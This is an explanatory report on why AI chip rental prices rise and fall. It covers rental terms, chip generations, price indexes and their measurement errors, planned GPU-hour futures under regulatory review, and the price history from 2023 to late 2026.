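# Why rental prices for AI chips fall: the competing explanations and how they are tested

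## How AI chips are rented and what sets the price

Companies that build and run AI need a lot of computing power, and many rent it by the hour instead of buying the machines. The hourly price rises when capacity is scarce and falls when machines stand idle, so investors and analysts use it to gauge demand for AI. The price fell from 2023 to 2025, rose through most of 2026, and dipped in May and June of that year and again from mid-October. Weaker demand can lower the price, but so can a wave of new chips or a large tenant subletting its surplus capacity. Each affects a different part of the market.

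### What a GPU-hour buys

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Most accelerators on the rental market are graphics processing units (GPUs) made by NVIDIA. Providers rent them by the GPU-hour, which covers the use of one accelerator for one hour, along with a share of its server, network, power and cooling.

Exchanges now plan to trade GPU-hours. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), the exchange operator CME Group has designed a futures contract for 730 GPU-hours, which is one chip running around the clock for a month. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, put the price of an H100, a widely rented NVIDIA chip, at $2.35 an hour on a one-year contract in March 2026. At that rate, a month costs about $1,700.

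Renting spares a company a large and risky purchase. Cheah, in *$2 H100s*, estimated in 2024 that one H100 cost $50,000 or more to install and maintain, excluding electricity and cooling. Buyers waited six months or longer for delivery at the worst of the 2023 shortage. New generations arrive every 18 to 24 months, according to *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), so a newer chip can outperform a purchased one soon after it is installed. A company that needs a thousand chips to train one model may have no use for them afterward.

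### The chip generations

Rental prices always refer to a particular chip, and five chips come up repeatedly. The A100 was the standard when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. NVIDIA (2022) had already introduced its successor, the H100, which reached customers in 2023. NVIDIA (2023) announced the H200 that November, and the B200 and B300 followed. The H100 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300 belong to the Blackwell generation. NVIDIA says the next generation, Rubin, is moving into full production.

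| Chip | Generation | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB per second) | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Ampere | 80 | 2.0 | 312 |
| H100 | Hopper | 80 | 3.35 | 989 |
| H200 | Hopper | 141 | 4.8 | 989 |
| B200 | Blackwell | about 180 | 8 | 2,250 |
| B300 | Blackwell | 268 | 8 | 2,250 |

The figures come from NVIDIA's product pages, SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* and, for the B200's memory speed, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300*. The memory figures show usable capacity, which for the Blackwell chips is a little less than the 192 and 288 GB quoted at launch. NVIDIA also sold a 40 GB version of the A100.

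Arithmetic speed matters most for training a model, while memory matters most for running the finished model for users, called inference, because the chip must hold the model and read it repeatedly while generating output. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 GB at two bytes each, which is too much for one H100 but just fits in an H200's memory. The H200 does arithmetic no faster than the H100, but NVIDIA reports that it runs a model of that size 1.9 times as fast. The B300 likewise has more memory than the B200, and its arithmetic is 1.5 times as fast in a coarse 4-bit format but no faster at 8 or 16 bits.

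Different chips therefore do different amounts of work in an hour. NVIDIA, citing SemiAnalysis benchmarks from April 2026, puts the cost of a million tokens (the units of text AI companies use to measure usage) at about $0.09 on an H100 and $0.02 on a B200, for the same open model. The two tests used different software, which may explain part of the gap.

### Who owns the chips and who rents them

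*AI Token Futures Market* estimates that NVIDIA holds more than 80 percent of the market for high-end AI GPUs, and likens its position to OPEC's in oil. NVIDIA's largest customers are the hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

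Much of that is never offered for rent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions presumably run mostly on their parents' machines, although Meta also rents from others. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, about three quarters of Google's computing power comes from TPUs, which Google designs itself and which the usual GPU price quotes don't include.

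Neoclouds are smaller cloud companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. One neocloud, CoreWeave, ran 43 data centres at the end of 2025 and took in $5.1 billion that year, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) lists 323 providers, up from 124 in SemiAnalysis's first count, though some of the increase may come from a wider search. Resellers such as Runpod, SF Compute and Vast.ai find renters for capacity that its holders don't need. Brokers match renters with providers. SemiAnalysis brokers some rentals itself, which gives it a close view of prices but also a commercial stake in the market it describes.

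The frontier labs, which train the most capable models, rent the biggest blocks of chips. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. But Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to users other than these labs, though the labs' share is growing. Other renters include startups, smaller labs and ordinary companies that run AI in their own products.

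### Terms of rental

The loosest arrangement is interruptible rental. The provider may take the chip back at short notice, so this arrangement suits work that can stop and resume. Cloud companies sell it as "spot instances", usually at a discount, but the discount can disappear in a shortage. SemiAnalysis reported that in early 2026 customers were competing to pay $14 per GPU-hour for interruptible B200s at Amazon. The financial term "spot price" is broader and covers any capacity that a customer can rent now without a long commitment, whether interruptible or on-demand.

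With on-demand rental, customers keep a chip for as long as they like and pay for the hours they use. Providers set a price and rarely change it. They cut it when too many chips are idle and raise it when all are rented, so one provider's posted price stays flat for months and then changes suddenly. SemiAnalysis concludes that the share of on-demand chips in use is a better day-to-day indicator of demand than their price.

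Reserved rental commits both sides, typically for one to five years. CoreWeave writes contracts of one to six years, mostly on "take-or-pay" terms, which means the customer must pay whether or not it uses the chips. Customers often pay part of the money in advance. Startups and smaller labs mostly sign for one to three years. The frontier labs dominate the market for four- and five-year terms, where a single deal can cover 50 or 100 megawatts of capacity, roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of the newest Blackwell chips. These labs get a secure supply and a say in how the provider builds the cluster. The contracts also help the provider borrow, and CoreWeave finances most of its building with debt backed by them. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the lease with the neocloud and then rents the chips to a lab, because lenders trust the hyperscaler's credit.

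### What sets the price

The number of installed chips is nearly fixed in the short run. According to Epoch AI data reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026, a stock too large to expand much within weeks. In spring 2026, customers ordering new Blackwell clusters had to wait until June or July, and other customers had already booked everything due to come online before August or September. Owners also have little reason to hold chips back when prices are low, because they have already paid for the hardware and any rent above the cost of power and upkeep is better than none.

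When the supply of chips is fixed, the rental price depends on the marginal renter. If chips go first to those willing to pay the most, the price settles near the most that the last renter to get one would pay. Other renters' willingness to pay three times as much does not raise it. This weakens an argument SemiAnalysis makes for ever higher prices, that users will tolerate large increases because AI tools return five to ten times their cost. That may well be true of a firm that uses AI heavily, but the marginal renter may be a startup on a small budget, whose returns could be far lower.

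In the long run, rents move toward the cost of adding chips, which includes the servers, the building, the power and a return for investors. Companies order more chips when rents exceed that cost, which pushes rents back down, and largely stop ordering when rents fall below it. Cheah calculated in 2024 that the owner of a new H100 needed about $2.85 an hour to do better than the stock market and would lose money below $1.65.

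High rents last only until new chips arrive, but low rents can last much longer, because chips already in place stay there (CoreWeave writes its servers off over six years) and the surplus shrinks only as demand grows or the machines wear out. The cost of supplying chips also changes. In early 2026 memory chips became much more expensive, and server makers raised their prices by more than the added cost. Some operators delayed or dropped their projects, which tightened the rental market further. Constellation Research's *CoreWeave Q2 stronger than expected, touts backlog* reports that CoreWeave was passing higher component costs on to customers and that its prices went up 25 percent in July. Each new generation of chips pushes rents on older chips down, because it does the same work for less money.

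### Training and inference

Training and inference can run on the same machines, and CoreWeave advertises that its customers can switch capacity between them, but demand for the two changes in different ways. A training run occupies hundreds or thousands of linked chips for weeks or months, and a lab that finishes or cancels one frees them all at once. Demand for inference depends on how many users there are and what they ask for. It continues day and night, and much of it fits on small clusters, so a decline would more likely appear as a slow rise in idle chips.

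Large clusters also have fewer possible renters. Cheah estimated that in 2024 fewer than 50 teams in the world might want 16 or more servers (128 chips) to train a model from scratch. Many others had found it cheaper to adapt a free model, which usually takes four servers or fewer. Cheah gives that switch as one reason H100 rents fell, because startups no longer needed the large clusters they had reserved in 2023.

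Which chips suit which work is less settled. Cheah expected inference to move to cheaper hardware and training to stay on the H100. By spring 2026, SemiAnalysis described nearly the opposite: large models ran best on the newest Blackwell systems, while the H100 was still good value for some training. It is also hard for outsiders to see how demand divides between training and inference. Epoch AI launched regular estimates of how much computing power the largest developers use for each only in September, with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

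### Why a small change in demand can move the spot price a lot

Most AI chip rental revenue comes from contracts rather than the spot market. Customers with commitments supplied 98 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, up from 88 percent in 2023, leaving about $100 million of its $5.1 billion from on-demand rental. Its backlog of contracted work was $60.7 billion at the end of 2025. Gerut (2026), in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*, put that backlog at $104 billion by August. CoreWeave seeks large customers and is an extreme case, and firms such as Runpod and Lambda have built businesses on flexible rental. But SemiAnalysis also finds that most rental by value is under contract, and that short-term capacity is often what is left after contracts are filled.

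An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a market has 100,000 identical chips. Tenants on multi-year contracts hold 90,000, and the other 10,000 are for rent by the hour. The renters without contracts want fewer chips as the hourly price goes up:

chips wanted = 16,000 − 2,000 × price in dollars

At $3, renters want exactly 10,000 chips, so every chip is rented. If demand drops by 2,000 chips at every price, a loss equal to 2 percent of the whole market, the first number in the formula becomes 14,000. The spot price then has to fall by a third, to $2, before renters will take all 10,000 chips.

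If all 100,000 chips had been for rent by the hour, to renters just as sensitive to price (160,000 − 20,000 × price), the same loss of demand would have lowered the price only to $2.90. The contracts make the fall ten times as large because they concentrate the lost demand on a tenth of the chips. Rents on the other 90,000 don't change until the contracts expire. Contracts amplify increases too, so 2,000 extra chips' worth of demand would raise the spot price to $4.

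Real prices adjust less neatly. An on-demand provider might hold its price at $3, renting out 8,000 chips and leaving 2,000 idle. Posted prices would not reveal the idle chips until the provider cut its price. Renters also move between the segments. In early 2026 the big labs were renewing their old H100 contracts, so chips that might have returned to the shorter-term market did not.

In the invented market, installing 2,000 new chips would also have lowered the price to $2, even with no loss of demand. The price would have fallen just as far if a contract tenant had sublet 2,000 chips it had stopped using. A fall in price could therefore come from a change in the stock of chips, the cost of adding to it, what the marginal renter will pay, or the share of the stock that tenants on long contracts keep for themselves.

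## How rental prices are measured

Unlike a barrel of oil, a GPU-hour has no public price that anyone can look up. Most rentals are private deals, and two companies can pay very different rates for identical capacity without knowing it, as The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* reports. Several firms therefore collect what prices they can and combine them into an index. Because each firm uses different prices from different sellers, their figures for the same chip on the same day can differ by more than a third, and an index can fall even when nobody is paying less.

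### The main indexes

The Ornn Compute Price Index, produced by Ornn, a start-up that sells pricing data, averages completed rentals and gives larger ones more weight. It therefore measures what renters paid rather than what sellers asked. Chowdhry (2026), in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*, describes the inputs as live-traded spot prices, so the index leaves out the long contracts that make up most of the market. Like posted prices, the average doesn't reflect idle chips until an owner accepts a lower rate. It also depends on which platforms are included. BriefGlance's *Ornn AI Brings GPU Pricing to Bloomberg, Taming the Compute Market* (2026) reports that H100 prices range from $2.50 to $12 an hour across platforms.

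Silicon Data (2025) launched a daily H100 index in May 2025, using 3.5 million prices from rental platforms, and now also publishes one for the B200. It converts different configurations to a standard one before combining their prices. Both indexes cover agreements outside the hyperscalers, which are the most expensive sellers. FX News Group's *CME Group, Silicon Data collaborate to launch compute futures* calls the indexes benchmarks for on-demand rates, but a third-party guide, *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, counts open marketplace listings among their inputs. Some of the prices are therefore probably asking prices.

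SemiAnalysis publishes two different series. Its one-year H100 index comes from a monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers. The firm takes the middle half of the contract prices and checks them against transaction data and deals it helped arrange. The headline figure is the midpoint of this range, which was $2.00 to $2.70 in March 2026. The survey covers the contracts that Ornn's index leaves out, but it could miss a two-week dip because it runs only once a month.

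The other series updates hourly. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, it combines prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and resellers, using at most one price per provider each hour and giving hyperscalers more weight. The H100 version also includes data from SemiAnalysis' contract survey, while the A100 and B200 versions use only prices collected from the market. Dividing the B200 figure by the H100 figure to get the generation premium therefore compares two different kinds of price.

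Platts, the division of S&P Global that publishes reference prices for oil, gas and electricity, announced Platts US GPU Compute on 1 December 2026. *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026) reports 16 daily price assessments. They cover four chips, each rented on-demand or interruptible, with prices per GPU-hour and per million output tokens. The token prices depend on how many tokens a chip produces in an hour as well as on the rent, so faster software can lower them while the rent stays the same.

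| Index | Inputs and weighting | Chips | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornn | Completed short-term rentals, weighted by volume | Include A100, H100, H200, B200 | Long contracts, idle chips |
| Silicon Data | Rentals outside the hyperscalers, converted to a standard configuration | H100, B200 | Hyperscalers, long contracts |
| SemiAnalysis, one-year | Monthly survey, midpoint of the middle half | H100 in the public version | Short rentals, moves within a month |
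| SemiAnalysis, composite | Market prices, hyperscalers weighted more, plus the survey for the H100 | A100, H100, B200 | Private discounts, except through the H100 survey |
| Platts | Separate on-demand and interruptible prices | H100, H200, B200, B300 | Reserved contracts, A100 |

### One chip, several prices

In early December 2026, the rental price of a B200 ranged from $6.62 to $8.92 an hour across four indexes. The highest figure was 35 percent above the lowest.

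A difference in sellers alone could produce a gap of that size, because hyperscalers charge far more than neoclouds for the same chip. Pulse, a small price publisher, illustrates its rules with hourly H100 prices of $6.88 at Amazon, $10.00 at Oracle, $10.98 at Google and $12.29 at Microsoft. The median is $10.49, roughly three times what neoclouds were advertising in October 2026.

Suppose that every neocloud rents out B200s at $6.62 and every hyperscaler at $13.52, about twice as much. An index of neoclouds alone would read $6.62. An index that gave hyperscalers a third of the weight would read:

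(2/3 × $6.62) + (1/3 × $13.52) = $8.92

The two indexes would then contain the same price for each seller. The hyperscaler price in this example is invented, and the real gap between the indexes probably also reflects discounts, rental terms and the timing of each reading. Only readings from the same index can show a change over time. An analyst who took $8.92 from one index in one week and $6.62 from another in the next would wrongly report a 26 percent fall.

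H100 rental prices showed a similar spread in October. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of completed neocloud rentals at $2.74 an hour on 16 October and a provisional median of $3.53 for advertised on-demand rates in the week of 12 to 18 October. The advertised figure was 29 percent higher, but EconoTimes warns against comparing the two directly.

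At most part of the 79-cent gap between the advertised median and the completed-rental index is a discount that a renter can negotiate. The advertised median came from 36 listings by 34 providers, so a tiny provider counted about as much as a large one. The index gives more weight to larger rentals, which often have lower rates. Renters also tend to take the cheapest offers first, which leaves the more expensive ones listed.

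Even in the completed-rental index, the direction of prices that day depended on the period measured. The index had fallen 1.8 percent in a week but was still 4.6 percent higher than 30 days earlier.

### Errors that create or hide a fall

Posted prices can fail to reflect large changes in what customers pay. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the SemiAnalysis one-year contract index rose from $1.70 to $2.35, while its hourly composite for the H100 fell from $2.84 to $2.80. Part of the difference is real, since one-year contracts and hourly rentals are different products. But on-demand H100s had sold out by February, so customers could no longer rent them at the posted price. SemiAnalysis finds that posted prices often change only after contract prices have moved. In a downturn, the same delay would hide a fall, because sellers could offer private discounts for weeks before cutting their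 list prices.

Changes in the mix of sellers, by contrast, can make the measured price fall when no seller has cut its price. Pulse publishes its hyperscaler median as long as three of the four companies report a price. In its example, losing Microsoft's price would lower the median from $10.49 to $10.00, a drop of nearly 5 percent. Losing Amazon's would raise it by about as much.

Wong (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations*, measured this kind of error using listings from the marketplace Vast.ai for five chip models, including the A100 and H100, over 190 test days. Wong sorted each model's listings into as many as six groups, by machine size and whether the machine was in a data centre, and took the median of the group prices as the daily benchmark. He then deleted about a fifth of the data in various ways and recalculated the benchmark.

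When whole days of data were deleted, the benchmark appeared on only 77 percent of days, but the published values were exactly right. When mainly the cheaper groups were deleted, it appeared on 86 percent of days but was wrong by about 8 percent on average, with nothing to alert its users. Carrying forward each group's last price for up to a week cut that error to under 1 percent. The test shows that a change in the mix of groups can easily shift the benchmark by more than a weekly move like October's 1.8 percent. It doesn't show how often commercial indexes go wrong, because the deletions were deliberate and covered a single marketplace.

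Sometimes a change in the mix of listings reflects a change in the market. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft that the company's oversight body has not approved, sets out complete rules for an index of listed prices. Every listing counts equally, but no provider can make up more than 25 percent of the weight. Nine listings at $3.50 and one at $2.50 average $3.40. If the cheap provider adds two more listings at $2.50, the average drops to $3.25. No seller has cut a price, but more cheap chips are idle, which is a sign of a weaker market.

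The filters that protect an index from faulty data can also remove real price cuts. Under the CF Benchmarks draft, a provider is dropped if its average price moves by more than 33 percent between one reading and the next. It returns only when its price is within 30 percent of the median for the remaining providers. Suppose a provider cuts its price from $3.60 to $2.30 while the others stay at $3.50. The provider is dropped because the cut is 36 percent, and it stays out because its new price is 34 percent below the others. The index does not reflect the cut until the other providers follow. SemiAnalysis also rejects implausible jumps in its composite. Such rules work well against typing errors, but they could hide the start of a sudden price war.

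Mixing interruptible and on-demand rentals has a similar effect to mixing sellers. Suppose on-demand chips cost $4, interruptible chips cost $2, and a fifth of the rentals in an index are interruptible. The average is $3.60. If the interruptible share doubles, the average falls 11 percent to $3.20, even though neither price has changed. Owners with idle machines have reason to offer more of them as interruptible rentals, so this error would tend to exaggerate a real slowdown. Platts avoids it by keeping the two types separate.

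Cluster size and networking are harder to correct for. The CF Benchmarks draft divides the price of a multi-chip machine by the number of chips, which treats a chip in a large training cluster and one in a standalone server as the same product. If small customers left the market, single-chip prices could fall sharply while large clusters stayed fully rented.

Clusters built from identical chips deliver different amounts of work, depending on how their owners connect and configure them. Silicon Data sells a performance test called SiliconMark to measure those differences. A provider could lower the price of a given amount of work by supplying better networking at the same hourly rate, and an index of hourly rates would not show the decrease.

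Thin trading makes all of these problems worse, particularly in an index that weights rentals by volume. If a week has nine rentals of 100 chips each at $3 and one rental of 900 chips at $2.40, the simple average price is $2.94, but the volume-weighted average is $2.70 because the large rental accounts for half the chips. If the next week has only the usual small rentals, the index returns to $3, so one customer has caused a 10 percent dip and recovery. A dip is more convincing when it also appears in an index that uses different sellers and a different kind of price.

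### The planned futures

Exchanges want to build futures on these indexes. A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date, so a company that rents chips could use one to cap its costs, and a data centre owner could use one to protect its income. The main planned contracts settle in cash, which means that nobody delivers a chip and the losing side pays the difference between the agreed price and the index.

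A company that buys one 730-hour H100 contract at $2.74 loses 730 × $0.24, or about $175, if the index stands at $2.50 on settlement. It loses the same amount whether the index fell because of a flaw or a real change in price. For the B200, the $2.30 difference between the highest and lowest indexes in early December would come to about $1,680 per contract.

CME Group plans H100 and B200 contracts on NYMEX, its energy exchange, that settle on Silicon Data's indexes. In May 2026, Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) announced cash-settled contracts on Ornn's index. *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (Chmiel, 2026) describes an ICE contract based on a different index, NATIVX COIL, which adjusts computing capacity for energy use. This contract may be a second product rather than a replacement. On 3 September, Nodal Exchange and the data company Compute Desk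 announced a plan covering Hopper and Blackwell chips, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*.

Kalshi, an exchange best known for bets on future events, was the first to offer contracts on AI chip rental prices. Smalera (2026), in *Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI's exposure may be different*, reports that Kalshi launched weekly and monthly contracts on A100, H200 and B200 rents on 14 July, which settle on Ornn's index. Kalshi also uses the contracts to publish forward curves.

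None of these contracts would protect every renter. Chmiel gives the example of a company that rents H200s in one region and hedges with a contract on an H100 or B200 index. The index may combine other locations and rental terms, so the company's costs could rise while the contract pays nothing.

### The regulator's review

US exchanges may list only futures that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. On 19 August 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces that rule, issued its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts*. The agency's preliminary view was that compute markets are "fragmented" and that prices form mainly in "opaque bilateral transactions". It added that dominant companies may have considerable power over prices, and that computing power may not yet be standardised or liquid enough to support a futures market.

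Several of the CFTC's questions concern ways to move an index deliberately. A provider might change its posted price, shift capacity onto or away from a platform that the index uses, or refuse to trade during the index's measurement period. A provider like CoreWeave, which earns little from on-demand rental, could cut its posted price, lose very little rent, and profit from a futures position that gains when the index falls. An index of completed rentals is harder to move this way because somebody has to rent the chips at the lower price, but a few large deals might be enough in a thin market.

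CME planned to launch its contracts on 5 October, but the CFTC's review has delayed them twice. On 21 September the CFTC extended the review by 45 days, to 9 November, citing "novel or complex" issues (金融界, *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变*, 2026). By late October it had received more than 100 responses to its request (Srinivasan, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, 2026). In November, *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (金融界, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported a further extension of at least 60 days, which rules out trading before early 2027. The regulator was still mainly worried about poor price transparency and possible manipulation in a market with a few dominant suppliers.

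ICE had given no launch date for its own contracts by 23 September (정 2026, *엔비디아 GPU도 원유처럼 선물거래⋯美 당국, 출시 연기*). CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected to the wait in August, asking why CME faced a long review when Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*).

### Who has a stake in the indexes

The CFTC also asked what to do when the companies best able to influence a reference price also supply the capacity or data behind it. The index publishers have commercial ties too. CME Group, DRW and Jump each own part of Silicon Data. Its indexes would settle CME's contracts, which DRW and Jump, both trading firms, may well trade. Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, wants the company to be an "independent referee", but has said that its investors are also its clients. The Next Web notes that such arrangements are common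 in commodity markets, where the firms that need a benchmark often pay for its creation.

Ornn operates a compute exchange, according to theCUBE's *Wayne Nelms, Ornn*, and benefits if more traders use contracts based on its index. SemiAnalysis brokers rentals and sells detailed price data to investors. S&P Global can profit from Platts without renting out chips, but only if cloud companies, their customers and traders adopt Platts prices.

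These ties don't prove that any index is wrong, or that any errors would all be in the same direction. A cloud company generally gains from a high index and a large renter from a low one, while a trading firm can profit either way. A trader would gain most from a brief distortion on the day a contract settles, which could look exactly like a short dip in demand.

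## What rental prices did from 2023 to December 2026

Rental prices for AI chips have fallen three times since 2023. The first fall lowered the H100's price from about $8 an hour to about $2 over about two years. The second began in May 2026 and was over for most chips by early September. The third began in mid-October 2026 and had not clearly ended by early December. Prices rose steeply between the falls. On Ornn's index, the B200 cost almost four times as much to rent in late November 2026 as in early March, even though the third fall had begun.

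No single index covers the whole period. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from one market participant's account, the one-year H100 contract figures from SemiAnalysis's survey, and most of the 2026 figures from Ornn's index of completed short-term rentals. Figures from these sources can't be joined into one series.

### The first fall, 2023 to 2025

The H100 arrived in March 2023. According to Cheah, whose company sells AI inference, it first rented for about $4.70 an hour, and startups rushing to train a model before their next funding round soon paid more than $8. For most of that year, renters could pay less than $4.70 only if they put down a large sum in advance. By the start of 2024, several providers were charging about $2.85. In August 2024, renters who bid for a small block of H100s for a few days or weeks could find them at $1 to $2 an hour, and that autumn seven resale markets offered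 them for less than $2. NVIDIA's marketing had projected $4 an hour for four years, but the market price dropped below that in less than 18 months.

A fall from $8 to $2 is 75 percent, but few renters saw their costs drop that much. The $8 was a shortage price, and the $2 was for small blocks that their holders no longer needed. Prices for similar rentals fell less. The ordinary rate fell 39 percent, from $4.70 to $2.85, by early 2024. Providers selling three- to five-year reservations asked for $4 or more in 2023 and about $2.85 in 2024, a drop of about 29 percent. Cheah expected large clusters with fast networking to keep costing at least $2.90. These are one trader's round numbers, not drawn from a fixed sample of deals, so they are better evidence of the direction and rough size of the fall than of any exact percentage.

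Prices kept falling in 2025, even for the newest chip. TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*, citing the Financial Times, reports that a B200 rented for about $3.20 an hour in early 2025 and $2.80 by the autumn, a drop of 12.5 percent. The average rate for the much older A100 was about $1.65 by then, down from about $2.40 when the chip came out in 2020. The hyperscalers left their rates largely unchanged, at more than $4 for an A100, while some smaller competitors charged as little as $0.40. The first fall therefore took place mainly at neoclouds and resellers, and customers who paid list price at Amazon or Microsoft saw little change.

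One-year H100 contracts reached their low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis's survey. Most people in the market expected H100 and H200 rents to drop much further as Blackwell chips arrived. Blackwell rents were also weak. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor who tracks Ornn's index, found that the B200 cost only $0.28 an hour more to rent than the H200 by November.

### The rise, October 2025 to May 2026

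Contract prices started rising first. The one-year H100 price passed $2 in late January 2026 and gained another 15 to 20 percent by mid-to-late February. SemiAnalysis put the March price at $2.35, 38 percent above the October low. The firm expected a further rise of 15 to 20 percent by the end of that month, which would have brought the price to roughly $2.65 to $2.90.

Some customers were probably already paying more than $2.70, the top of the survey's middle range. SemiAnalysis heard of customers renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had signed two or three years before, and according to Cheah, long reservations cost $4 or more in 2023 and about $2.85 in 2024. SemiAnalysis also looked for a cluster of only 64 H100s or H200s and found that half the providers it asked were completely sold out.

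The B200's spot price rose later and much faster. On Ornn's index it went from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April, a 114 percent increase. Over the same weeks its premium over the H200 widened to $1.80, which puts the H200 at about $3.15. Tunguz also found that the price gap between the cheapest and most expensive B200 providers had more than doubled since September 2025. Some providers still rented out B200s for little more than the price of an H200, so a renter who searched widely could have avoided much of the increase.

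The starting figure of $2.31 is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's report that by March it was almost impossible to find a B200 for any length of time. The few rentals completed in early March may have been unusually cheap, in which case 114 percent overstates the rise. The price clearly rose, though, because it kept climbing. TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, reports a B200 price of $6.11 on 30 May, a record at the time.

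Tunguz's rule of thumb is that spot prices lead contract prices by about 90 days. The order looks different at the start of this rise, because one-year H100 contracts had been getting more expensive for months when the B200's spot price was $2.31. The 2026 rise was therefore under way well before the spring surge in spot prices, though this doesn't disprove the rule, since the comparison involves two chips as well as two kinds of rental.

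### The second fall, May to August 2026

The H200's rental price was the first to start falling. BeInCrypto's *Nvidia’s Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper* reports that it dropped from about $7 to about $4 on Ornn's index in the three weeks ending in late May. That 43 percent fall was the steepest of 2026 for any chip.

It is also the least reliable of the year's figures. In late April the H200 had cost about $3.15 on the same index, so the price must have more than doubled within about two weeks before it collapsed. Even after the collapse, it was about 27 percent higher than in April. The $7 price was also higher than any that Ornn's index had recorded for the B200, a newer and much faster chip. Few renters who could choose between the two would have paid that much for an H200, so the $7 price was probably a brief spike set by a small number of rentals.

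Rental prices for the other two chips, the H100 and the B200, peaked five days apart. According to Leodex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026), the H100 reached $2.94 on 25 May and then fell 3 to 9 percent, which would put it between $2.68 and $2.85. (Leodex attributes the $2.94 to Ornn's H100 derivatives product, which may differ slightly from the index.) The B200, which peaked after the H100, had fallen by 22 June. Traders on Kalshi at the time thought it unlikely to pass its old high.

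The H100's rental price probably reached its low in August. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports an Ornn price of $2.69 in early August and a range from the mid-$2s to more than $3 over the following month. A low of about $2.50 would be 15 percent below the May high. By 7 September the price had reached $3.28, well above that high.

The B200's low fell somewhere between June and late August, and its depth is uncertain. The date of its recovery is clearer. SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a Chinese financial news feed, put the B200 at $9.07 in late November and 48 percent above its level on 26 August. The August price was therefore:

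$9.07 ÷ 1.48 = about $6.13

The B200's rental price returned to its May record within three months of setting it. On 7 September the price was $6.75, and the Kalshi traders had been wrong.

The H200 took longer to recover. On 7 September its price was $4.56, still 35 percent below the $7 of early May, and it didn't pass $7 until some time in the next two months. However, it never fell all the way back to its April price. Whether the H200 had a long slump or a short spike therefore depends on how much weight the $7 reading deserves.

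### The autumn climb and the third fall

Between 7 September and early November, the B200's rental price rose 47 percent on Ornn's index and the H200's rose about 70 percent. The B300's price stopped rising first, in mid-October. The B200's peaked on 8 November and the H200's on 11 November.

SpaceX资讯 reported from Ornn's data that by about 23 November the rental price of the B300 had fallen 24 percent from its high to $10.87, the H200 16 percent to $6.53, and the B200 8.8 percent to $9.07. Those figures put the highs at about $14.30 for the B300, $7.80 for the H200, and $9.95 for the B200. SpaceX, which rents out chips on a large scale, also cut its prices for small Blackwell clusters around this time.

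These falls reversed only part of the earlier rise. The B200's hourly price had risen by about $3.82 since 26 August, then fell by $0.88, or 23 percent of that rise. The H200's fall reversed about two fifths of its rise since 7 September.

Other sources agree that the market softened in November. SemiAnalysis told its clients that rents had still been rising when it last updated its model, a few weeks earlier. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes sellers struggling with surplus supply in the weeks before it was published.

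EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) seems to contradict them, reporting that GPU rental prices rose that month, based on monthly figures for providers other than the hyperscalers. But a monthly figure can rise while the daily price is falling. Suppose a price climbs steadily from $8 on 1 October to $10 on 8 November, then slides to $9 by the end of the month. It has dropped 10 percent from its peak, yet the November average is about 9 percent higher than October's. Over the whole year, rents clearly rose. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) used Silicon Data's prices to show that rents had risen while the price of AI output fell.

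In the last week of November, the fall seemed to pause for every chip except the B300. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives these implied prices, from an index it doesn't name:

| Chip | Price on 28 November | Change in a week |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | +2.1% |
| H200 | $6.88 | +14.7% |
| B200 | $9.52 | +4.7% |
| B300 | $10.85 | −5.7% |

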